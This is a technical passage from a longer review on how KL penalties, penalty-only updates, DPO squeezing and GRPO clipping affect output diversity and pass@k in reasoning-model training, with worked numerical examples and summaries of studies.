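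If the better mode had started at 90 per cent, entropy would have fallen from the outset. The table also applies to a natural-gradient run without a penalty, because Liu's formula for that run is the same, with training time in place of 1/β. Under that update rule, stopping early leads to the same distribution as applying a strong penalty.

If the worse mode in the table is simply wrong, the early rise reflects only growing uncertainty about whether the policy will be right.

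### Nonzero is not enough

Some researchers take the formula for G as a guarantee of diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a model that writes solutions against another that judges their steps, contains a proof that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, in which the policy produces only one output or a few. The proof is that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does G, because an exponential is never zero.

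The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow in any useful sense. With the gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the lesser output keeps a probability of 1 in 22,000, so a user would need about 15,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it. The effective number of modes is 1.0005. The guarantee also isn't unique to penalised policies. Any softmax policy with finite logits, including every collapsed policy in the earlier experiments with 20 outputs, gives every output some probability.

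### Does the target explain the collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues claim that two common settings make the target distribution itself narrow, so correct optimisation would collapse diversity. One is a weak KL penalty with varied rewards, and the other is equal rewards with a reference model that favours some outputs over others. According to the 2026 conference abstract, this happens "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

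The claim holds when rewards vary, as the exponential factor shows. When rewards are equal, it depends on what counts as collapse. The paper calls a target "multimodal" only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, and a 9 to 1 split arguably fails that test. But the reference model already had that split, so an objective that preserves it has not reduced diversity, only failed to add it.

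In their main test on a language model, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer the same reward if it was correctly formatted. They varied β and the random seed, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the model already gave more often before this training.

This is strong evidence of collapse, but the target does not explain it. The optimum keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β, so a run should end with a single answer only if the untrained model almost never gave the other one. No run should end with only 2s, which the untrained model gave less often. The frequency factor and chance in sampling explain both results better, and they affect the course of training rather than its target.

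The second running example suggests why the penalty didn't reverse the drift in these runs. Once training without a penalty has brought the probabilities of the correct outputs A and B to 0.90 and 0.09, the reward still raises their log-ratio at a rate of about 0.008. A KL penalty lowers it at about 0.26β, so the two balance at β ≈ 0.03. At β = 0.001, the penalty offsets only about 3 per cent of the drift, so A's lead would grow well past 10 to 1. The penalty would eventually reverse the drift, since the reward's effect fades as the last errors disappear, but a real run would probably stop long before then.

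Sinha and colleagues write that a KL penalty needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. For outputs with equal rewards, this is true during training, but the penalty's weight β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum.

The optimum is also very flat. In the first running example, a policy that drops method B has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference model, compared with 0.22 for the policy that keeps both methods and drops only the errors. With β at 0.001, this difference equals 0.0005 of reward, or 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The objective favours the policy with both methods, but so slightly that almost any other influence could outweigh it.

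Huang, Wu and colleagues report measurements consistent with this. They took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at its best point in training and continued training with β between 0.001 and 1, using that checkpoint as the reference. After 100 steps, a larger β had greatly reduced the divergence used in the penalty, which averages over the current policy's outputs. It had much less effect on the opposite divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs and so rises when the policy stops producing some of them. They did not count solution methods, so some of the lost variety may have been in wording.

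Training also doesn't necessarily reach a narrow target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat, using a preference model's scores as rewards, which do vary. Ten answers to a prompt fell into an average of 4.01 distinct kinds before training and 3.96 after ordinary GRPO, a difference well within measurement error. Variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 on one measure, while variety in wording rose on another. After three passes over 10,000 prompts, the policy was still far from giving only one kind of answer.

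### Forward and reverse penalties

The penalty used so far is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's outputs. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's outputs instead. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and many researchers have hoped that switching to a forward penalty would protect diversity.

The labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two humps, minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve on one hump, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the fitted distribution being unable to match the target. When they used a distribution flexible enough to match it exactly, minimising either divergence recovered both humps.

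Another problem with the intuition is that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, whereas the textbook contrast concerns distance from the target. With a reverse penalty, training does minimise a reverse divergence from a target, G. But GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, training with a forward penalty does not minimise a forward divergence from any fixed target. To minimise a forward divergence from G, one would have to train the model to imitate samples from G. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own best answers do something close to this.

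A forward penalty does have an optimum of its own:

β × ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a constant just above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the forward penalty, like the reverse one, leaves a 9 to 1 ratio unchanged.

The choice of divergence makes a large difference when rewards are unequal. The table below considers two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and shows the probability of the lower-reward output at the optimum. The last column uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and averages the two results. Its values follow from the formula in the proof by Huang and colleagues, whose concentration theorem for GRPO appeared earlier.

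| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 3.4 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 0.001 | less than 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 200 | less than 1 in 10⁸⁷ |

The same β gives different penalty strengths for different divergences, so the trend down each column matters more than comparisons across a row. As β falls, the lesser output fades roughly in proportion to β under a forward penalty and exponentially under the other two. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. This understates how much the type matters when rewards vary and the penalty is weak, which is one of the settings they warn about.

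Switching from a reverse to a forward penalty is equivalent to changing the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a transformation of the reward that makes the optimum under a reverse penalty the same as the optimum under a forward penalty with the original reward. The transformation keeps the order of the rewards but changes their spacing. In the table's second row, switching to a forward penalty is equivalent to keeping the reverse penalty and shrinking the reward gap from 0.1 to 0.03.

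### Can another divergence prevent concentration?

Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty of these three kinds can always prevent concentration. Each divergence has a finite threshold. When the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by β, exceeds that threshold, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. These rewards apply to whole strategies and include the spillover described earlier, so two correct methods can have different rewards even under a pass-or-fail check. The proof assumes that the rewards stay constant over a short stretch of training and that the reference model gives every strategy some probability.

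The thresholds in the proof are only sufficient, and they are a poor guide to which penalty is safest. For two equally likely strategies and 99 per cent concentration, they are about 4.6 for reverse KL, 50 for forward KL and 69 for Jensen-Shannon. The exact values for this case are 4.6, 49.5 and 1.8. Forward KL therefore tolerates a gap about ten times as large as reverse KL does, and Jensen-Shannon tolerates the smallest gap even though it has the highest threshold in the proof.

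The theorem doesn't show that real reward gaps are large enough to matter, and someone who knows the largest possible gap can choose β accordingly. But β also controls how strongly the policy shifts away from wrong answers. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reverse penalty with β = 0.22 prevents either of two strategies that start equally likely from exceeding 99 per cent probability. With the same β, even the optimal policy would be right only about half the time on a problem that the reference model solves 1 per cent of the time. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw this trade-off in practice when their strongest penalty kept training stable but the model stopped improving.

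Li et al. (2026), however, argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that changing the divergence does help. They attribute the policy's narrowing to the reverse KL penalty, and replace it with a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty that they estimate on samples from the initial model. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, they report higher pass@1 and pass@k than with GRPO, and less forgetting of other skills.

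These results can hold even if the textbook intuition is wrong. A forward penalty has a less concentrated optimum when rewards differ, as the table shows, but it also changes the course of training. A reverse penalty estimated from the policy's own answers gives no information about a method that the policy has stopped producing. Samples from the initial model keep including that method, and each such sample makes it more likely again. Li et al. call this a "rehearsal mechanism". Since their method changes both the divergence and the source of the samples, the gains do not show which change is responsible. The Jensen-Shannon results are especially hard to attribute to the optimum, because the Jensen-Shannon optimum concentrates at least as readily as the reverse KL optimum.

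The argument about forgetting is also open to dispute, because the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the opposite case for models that already have several modes. Fitting a new target by forward KL, as in supervised fine-tuning, can draw probability away from an old mode, whereas reverse KL can move one mode towards the target and leave the old one intact. The two claims do not strictly conflict, however, because the textbook compares divergences from the new target, while Li et al. use a divergence to keep the policy near the initial model.

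Huang and colleagues compared their method with baselines that included GRPO with a Jensen-Shannon penalty, citing Li et al. Across two models and four tests, GRPO with this penalty scored higher than plain GRPO in five cases and lower in three, with differences from −6.9 to +5.9 percentage points. An ordinary KL penalty changed the scores by between −1.8 and +3.4 points. The scores are average accuracies over four attempts, so they are evidence against a reliable gain in pass@1 but don't show whether the Jensen-Shannon penalty preserved more solution methods.

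## Where probability goes when an output is penalised

A KL penalty restrains the whole policy. Training can also correct a single output, making a bad answer less likely after the system produces it. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the other outputs together gain whatever probability the bad one loses. The gain isn't spread evenly, and some of the other outputs can also become less likely.

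### One penalty, step by step

A penalty is the earlier softmax update with a negative advantage. At an advantage of −1, a step of size η lowers the penalised output's logit by η(1 − p), where p is that output's probability. It raises every other output's logit by η times that output's probability, so the most probable of these outputs gets the largest increase.

Suppose a policy gives three outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the step size is 1. Penalising the least likely output changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. Penalising the most likely output changes them by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then rescaled so that all three sum to 1.

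| Penalised output | Commonest | Middle | Rarest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Rarest | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Commonest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Penalising the rarest output also lowers the middle output's probability, even though the middle output's logit rises. This happens because the most common output's logit rises twice as much, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Penalising the most common output, by contrast, makes the policy's probabilities more even.

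For small steps, an unpenalised output becomes more probable exactly when its probability plus the penalised output's exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 here. When the rarest output is penalised, the middle one becomes less probable because its total is only 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Penalising the most common output always makes every other output more probable, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability.

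Even the flattening penalty raises the ratio of the middle output's probability to the rarest output's from 3 to about 3.7. If those two outputs were equally correct methods and the most common output were an error, penalising the error would favour the more common method, much as rewarding successes does.

The proportional rule describes only the unpenalised outputs. When the penalised output is the most likely one, its fall in probability can outweigh the widening gaps among the rest, as in the last row of the table. The rule therefore does not always support the conclusion in *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) that negative feedback makes the rich richer and speeds an irreversible collapse. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) is more careful, stating that the top-ranked token's logit rises most when the penalty falls on another token.

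### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term "squeezing effect" for the case where probability concentrates. They prove that a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of the most probable alternative. If the starting distribution is uniform, all the other outputs gain equally. If it is sharply peaked, nearly all of them lose probability to the most probable one, because the sum of squared probabilities is close to 1 and few outputs can pass the test for gaining probability.

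The effect is strongest when the penalised output was already very unlikely. Suppose the example policy has a fourth output with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and training penalises it with the same step size. The logits of the other three rise by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their probabilities become 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. The penalised output had almost no probability to lose, so almost all of the most likely output's 0.08 gain came from the other two outputs, which were not penalised.

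Ren and Sutherland showed this with a small classifier that chose among 50 classes and favoured classes 5 to 11. When they penalised class 11, the most probable, its probability went mainly to other likely classes such as 6, 9 and 10. When they penalised class 42, which had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the probability of class 11 rose sharply and even those of 6, 9 and 10 fell heavily. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and finds that shrinking the penalty on extremely unlikely outputs preserves entropy.

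Such penalties are common in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against a reference model. In the usual form, people or other models wrote the answers beforehand, so the model in training might rarely produce either. DPO still penalises the rejected answer every time its pair comes up, whereas a model learning on-policy, from answers it has just produced, would encounter a 1-in-100,000 output only about once in 100,000 draws.

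Rewarding the preferred answer only partly offsets the side effects of penalising the rejected one. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same, so both tokens share a softmax. The side effects of the reward and the penalty cancel, and the update only raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. After that the texts diverge, so the penalty on each later token of the rejected answer has no matching reward.

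Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in language models by running DPO on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. The model got better at separating preferred from rejected answers, but both eventually became less probable, as did rewordings of them and unrelated answers. The researchers then went through the preferred answers token by token and recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Probability had moved to the tokens that were already most probable, whether or not they belonged to a good answer.

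Their remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalties would fall on likely outputs. The top-ranked tokens then gained less probability during DPO. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary model's in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. The extra training had made the answers slightly worse before DPO, so the later gain fits the squeezing account, though it doesn't measure diversity directly.

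In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) change the penalty itself. DPO already weakens its updates once the model clearly separates the preferred answer from the rejected one, but they argue that moderately easy rejected answers still produce harmful updates. They multiply the penalty by a weight that approaches zero as the rejected answer becomes improbable, and they draw most rejected answers from the current model. With this method, a 72-billion-parameter model for images and text reached 74.6 per cent accuracy on one broad test, compared with 71.1 per cent with plain DPO.

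Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write convincing but wrong solutions. Using these as the rejected answers in DPO gave all three tested models their best average scores, ahead of using ordinary wrong answers. This agrees only loosely with the squeezing account, because models may simply learn more from convincing errors, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than entropy.

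Stored penalties may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's rewards from its penalties. It finds no clear sign that the penalties steer the model on familiar data, but they shape its behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. This may help explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

### Learning from failures alone

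Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only with penalties did not narrow quickly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if penalties concentrated probability on the outputs it already favoured. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a standard collection of competition-style questions, sampling eight answers per problem. One version learned only from correct answers, each with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong ones, each with a reward of −1. They tested both versions on MATH and two smaller competition sets, AIME 2025 and AMC23, and compared them with the untrained model and with GRPO.

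| Test | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| | Positive only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| | Negative only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| | GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| AIME 2025 | None | 6.1 | 17.9 | 30.8 | 46.7 |
| | Positive only | 11.6 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| | Negative only | 10.0 | 24.1 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
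| | GRPO | 10.3 | 24.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| AMC23 | None | 41.0 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| | Positive only | 62.6 | 77.5 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| | Negative only | 60.9 | 83.2 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| | GRPO | 61.7 | 80.0 | 93.4 | 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without giving the model any correct answers to imitate. It also matched or beat the untrained model at every k. Training on successes alone improved single-attempt accuracy too, but Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fell below the untrained model's for k above 8. On MATH this happened by k = 4. On AIME the success-trained and untrained models stayed nearly level until k = 256, where the gap was one problem out of 30, so the MATH results are the strongest evidence of a difference.

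Token entropy on held-out problems followed the same order. It dropped fast under positive-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's under negative-only training, with GRPO in between. Token entropy does not measure how many solution methods the model still used.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-4B, training it with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Negative-only training brought pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent and pass@64 to 98.0 per cent, about the same as GRPO and close to the model's scores with that mode on. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same contrast in entropy for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions.

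However, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. A mixture that kept the penalties at full strength and cut the rewards to a tenth avoided the decline. It matched the best pass@1 on MATH, 76.6 per cent, and still reached 96.7 per cent on pass@256.

### Common or rare, rewarded or penalised

The conflict with the squeezing effect is smaller than it seems, because on-policy training mostly penalises outputs the model produces often, whereas training on stored pairs can penalise outputs it almost never produces. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate formula for how one update changes the entropy of the next token, and sort updates into four kinds.

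| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Entropy falls as the favourite strengthens | Entropy rises as an alternative gains |
| Penalised | Entropy rises as the favourite weakens | Entropy falls as probability returns to the favourite |

In their formula, an output counts as rare if its probability is below e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that point in the answer. For the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this threshold is about 0.41, so the middle output counts as rare. That is why penalising it lowered entropy in the earlier table.

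Hao and colleagues tested the four cells separately during GRPO training, treating tokens with a probability above 0.8 as common and those below 0.2 as rare. Entropy rose relative to ordinary GRPO when they ignored 10 per cent of the updates in either entropy-lowering cell, or doubled the weight of 10 per cent of the updates in either entropy-raising cell. The opposite changes lowered entropy, and larger fractions had larger effects. These interventions are good evidence for the direction of each effect. The formula predicts size less reliably, with a linear correlation of only about 0.4 between predicted and measured changes for individual tokens.

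They also repeated the positive-only and negative-only comparison. Entropy again collapsed under rewards alone and stayed high under penalties alone. They explain that most sampled tokens are common ones, so the left-hand column of the table dominates.

### Why frequency is not the whole answer

That explanation is incomplete, because each penalty on a rare output lowers entropy by more than each penalty on a common one raises it. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) gives the exact rates for small steps. In the three-output policy, penalising the most common output raises entropy at a rate of 0.134, while penalising the middle one lowers it at 0.190 and penalising the rarest lowers it at 0.238. These changes sum to zero when weighted by how often each output is drawn, so penalising every draw equally has no average effect on entropy.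 On-policy penalties raise entropy on average only if they fall on common outputs more often than they would from sampling alone.

The same cancellation applies to positive-only and negative-only training. In the earlier policy, the correct outputs A and B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the wrong output C has a probability of 0.3. Penalising C changes the three logits by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.7. Because C is sampled 30 per cent of the time, the average changes are +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21. Rewarding A and B while ignoring C gives exactly the same averages, as does the ordinary update with both. The schemes differ only by a constant added to every reward, which cancels out under exact sampling. In this idealised setting, learning from failures favours the more common correct output just as much as learning from successes does.

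The two schemes must therefore differ in practice because of something the averages leave out, and one candidate is clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep them stable, it ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction, and the limit is often 20 per cent. Rare tokens reach that limit most easily. Clipping therefore removes many of the updates that would raise entropy in positive-only training and many of those that would lower it in negative-only training. Zhu and colleagues and Hao and colleagues all made several updates per batch, so clipping could have affected their results.

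Hao and colleagues also varied the clipping limits in ordinary GRPO. Letting the probability of rewarded tokens rise further slowed or reversed the fall in entropy. When penalties stopped after a token's probability had fallen by 10 per cent, entropy rose throughout training, but with a limit of 20 per cent or more it dropped towards zero. Clipping plausibly explains the gap between positive-only and negative-only training, but this is an inference from these results.

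Chance is another possible cause. When all eight answers to a problem are correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and negative-only training has nothing to penalise. Positive-only training still rewards all eight, so the solution method that was sampled more often becomes more likely. On average these gains favour neither method, but a large lead tends to last because the rarer method is seldom sampled and rewarded.

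### When penalties go too far

Wang and colleagues identify a setting in which even uniform penalties change entropy. Many training systems sample only from the most probable tokens, either a fixed number (top-k) or just enough to cover a set share of the probability (top-p), but then update the full policy. If the sampler keeps only the two most probable outputs of the example policy, it draws them two thirds and one third of the time. Penalising every draw by the same amount then changes the three logits by −0.067, −0.033 and +0.1 on average. The excluded output is never drawn, so it is never penalised, and its logit rises each time another output is. Rewarding every draw has the reverse effect.

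This makes entropy depend on a seemingly unrelated choice about how to score answers that hit the length limit. When Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with truncated sampling, entropy rose if they counted those answers as failures and fell if they left them out. With exact sampling, the difference was about a thirtieth as large. The rise also reinforced itself, because a flatter policy puts more probability on the tokens that the sampler excludes. In runs of 100 steps, entropy exploded under truncated sampling but not under exact sampling. On a 9-billion-parameter model, two corrections each improved held-out accuracy by more than 8 percentage points within ten steps. Hao and colleagues trained without a top-p cut-off, so this drift is unlikely to explain their negative-only result.

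Squeezing may still occur in on-policy training. A long wrong answer contains some improbable tokens, and standard training penalises them along with the rest. Improbable tokens are seldom sampled, but they receive full-sized penalties when they are. Zhu and colleagues' formula multiplies each penalty by the token's probability, which alone would make these penalties negligible, but their training loss also divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling. The two factors cancel on freshly sampled answers.

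Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that this squeezing limits exploration once the policy is peaked. When they trained with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems, pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not keep rising with more steps. Squeezing could cause such a stall, but so could the frequency factor in rewards. Their remedy alternates GRPO with imitation of the model's own answers, preferably its less likely ones. It raised pass@128 by ten points on one competition set, which shows that supporting rare answers can help, but not that penalties had suppressed them.

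Penalties are also the only reliable feedback on some tasks. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that between 20 and 67 per cent of the programs that passed such tests were incorrect, depending on the model and the problem set. Their method penalises only the failures, and each penalty fades once the failed answer is less likely than under the reference model. Averaged over five benchmarks in coding, logic and mathematics, the method raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 to 52.9 per cent, compared with 48.9 for GRPO and 50.7 for the mixture with weakened rewards. Part of that gain comes from not rewarding incorrect programs, so the comparison is not a clean test of diversity.

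Xu and colleagues also scale each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed the check, so the penalty is zero if every answer failed. Penalising them all would free probability without any evidence about where it should go, and the model could move to new errors, which training would then have to penalise.

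## Does narrowing cost reasoning models ability?

In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH, but the model solved slightly fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each than it had before training. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how common such losses are and whether they mean that training removes abilities.

### The crossover and the first replies

The dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models. Their mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models solved more on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter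 base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. The base models already gave the trained models' solutions a high probability, and six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range.

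*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two early replies. One is that pass@k is the wrong measure, because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, whereas RLVR improves the reasoning itself. The other is that training had been too short. The developers of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, argued that longer training across varied domains lets a model solve more problems.

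Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by hand. Among the hardest questions the models solved in a school-level set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, but they give no sign that guessing explains the base models' lead.

The evidence on longer training is less favourable to the second reply, at least when the extra training repeats the same problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

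The same study followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so pass@256 fell overall despite these gains. Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, which is negative-only training restricted to hard problems, raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

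Their explanation is that a problem with one success in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so further updates can only sharpen the policy. This is usually right, but the one success can be luck. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5 per cent, it still succeeds at least once in eight attempts about 4 per cent of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72 per cent.

### How large is the loss?

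Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. Evaluators calculate every point on a curve from the same samples, so an unlucky set of problems can shift a long stretch of it. Yang therefore counts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, using a confidence band that covers the whole curve. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

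The token limit can also create or hide a crossover, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31 per cent of answers from the base model behind DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 12 per cent of answers from DeepScaleR itself. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 had adequate statistical support.

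Yang then compared four trained models with their base models on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 128 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

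ProRL was the main example of longer training expanding a model's range, but it falls behind here. These are all mathematics problems, though, and its developers' claim also covered other domains. The two larger models show no crossover within 128 attempts, but four models are too few to show that size is the reason.

In a more controlled test, Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter base model with four versions of GRPO and tested the results on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, but only one of these crossovers was statistically significant. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and none of these deficits was distinguishable from zero. A fifth model, trained to imitate reference solutions, solved 24 more problems than the base model, a statistically significant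 lead. This agrees with the earlier result on distillation, since reference solutions contain information that the model's own samples lack.

In these measurements from late 2026, the original finding still holds for some models, but the losses are around 2 per cent of problems, well below the 9 points on Minerva.

### How losing a method can lose a problem

As the earlier example with methods A and B showed, narrowing on a single problem does not by itself lower pass@k, which depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. Liu proves a stronger result for the idealised case in which each problem has its own policy, trained by gradient flow. No problem's success rate can then fall, because training follows the gradient of that rate upward. Apart from the randomness of small samples, a drop in success rate therefore requires something that different problems share.

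Suppose a model has two strategies and chooses between them in the same proportions on every problem. Strategy 1 solves only problem X, 80 per cent of the time. Strategy 2 solves only problem Y, 20 per cent of the time. With an even mix, the model solves X 40 per cent of the time and Y 10 per cent of the time. If training shifts the mix to 95 per cent Strategy 1 and 5 per cent Strategy 2, the success rates become 76 per cent on X and 1 per cent on Y.

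| Attempts (k) | Pass@k with a 50/50 mix | Pass@k with a 95/5 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.508 |
| 16 | 0.907 | 0.574 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The curves cross at the third attempt. Training shifts probability towards strategy 1 because it succeeds 40 per cent of the time averaged over both problems, compared with 10 per cent for strategy 2. Dropping strategy 2 completely would raise pass@1 by only another 0.015, to 0.40, but would cut pass@64 from 0.74 to 0.50. A crossover need not mean that the model has lost an ability. As the last row shows, the model will almost certainly solve Y within a thousand attempts if strategy 2 keeps 5 per cent of the probability.

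The damage is greatest on problems like Y, which the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts the same pattern but attributes it to the randomness of finite samples. In its idealised model, training can settle on a wrong answer before sampling a rare correct one. Narrowing does little damage on problems that the base model cannot solve in the first place.

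### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu formalizes the two-strategy picture as a theorem. The model has a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and training changes only the mix. A free lunch is a change in the mix that raises the success rate on at least one problem and lowers it on none.

The main assumption is exclusive specialisation, which means that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems. The strategies' probabilities add up to 1, so making one more likely makes another less likely, and the success rate falls on the problems that only the second can solve. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on some problem.

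More generally, Liu proves that there is no free lunch exactly when the problems can be given positive weights that make every strategy's weighted total success rate the same. In the example, the weights could be 1 for X and 4 for Y, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. Moving to the 95/5 mix raised X's success rate by 0.36 and lowered Y's by 0.09, and these changes cancel under those weights.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. In Liu's counterexample, three strategies each have a problem on which they do best:

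| Problem | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Near-generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Moving from a 60/40 mix of the specialists to the near-generalist leaves success on problem 1 at 0.96, raises it on problem 2 from 0.94 to 0.96, and raises it on problem 3 from 0.50 to 1. Average success rises by 0.173 without falling on any problem. Moving to a strategy that was at least as good as the others on every problem would also improve success without lowering it on any problem.

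Even under exclusive specialisation, the pass@k curves do not always cross. To guarantee a crossover, Liu also assumes that the only strategies able to solve the hardest problems have below-average success overall, as strategy 2 does. In the main simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases that met this assumption and in none of the 400 that did not, though an appendix gives a crossover rate of 15 per cent for cases that did not meet it.

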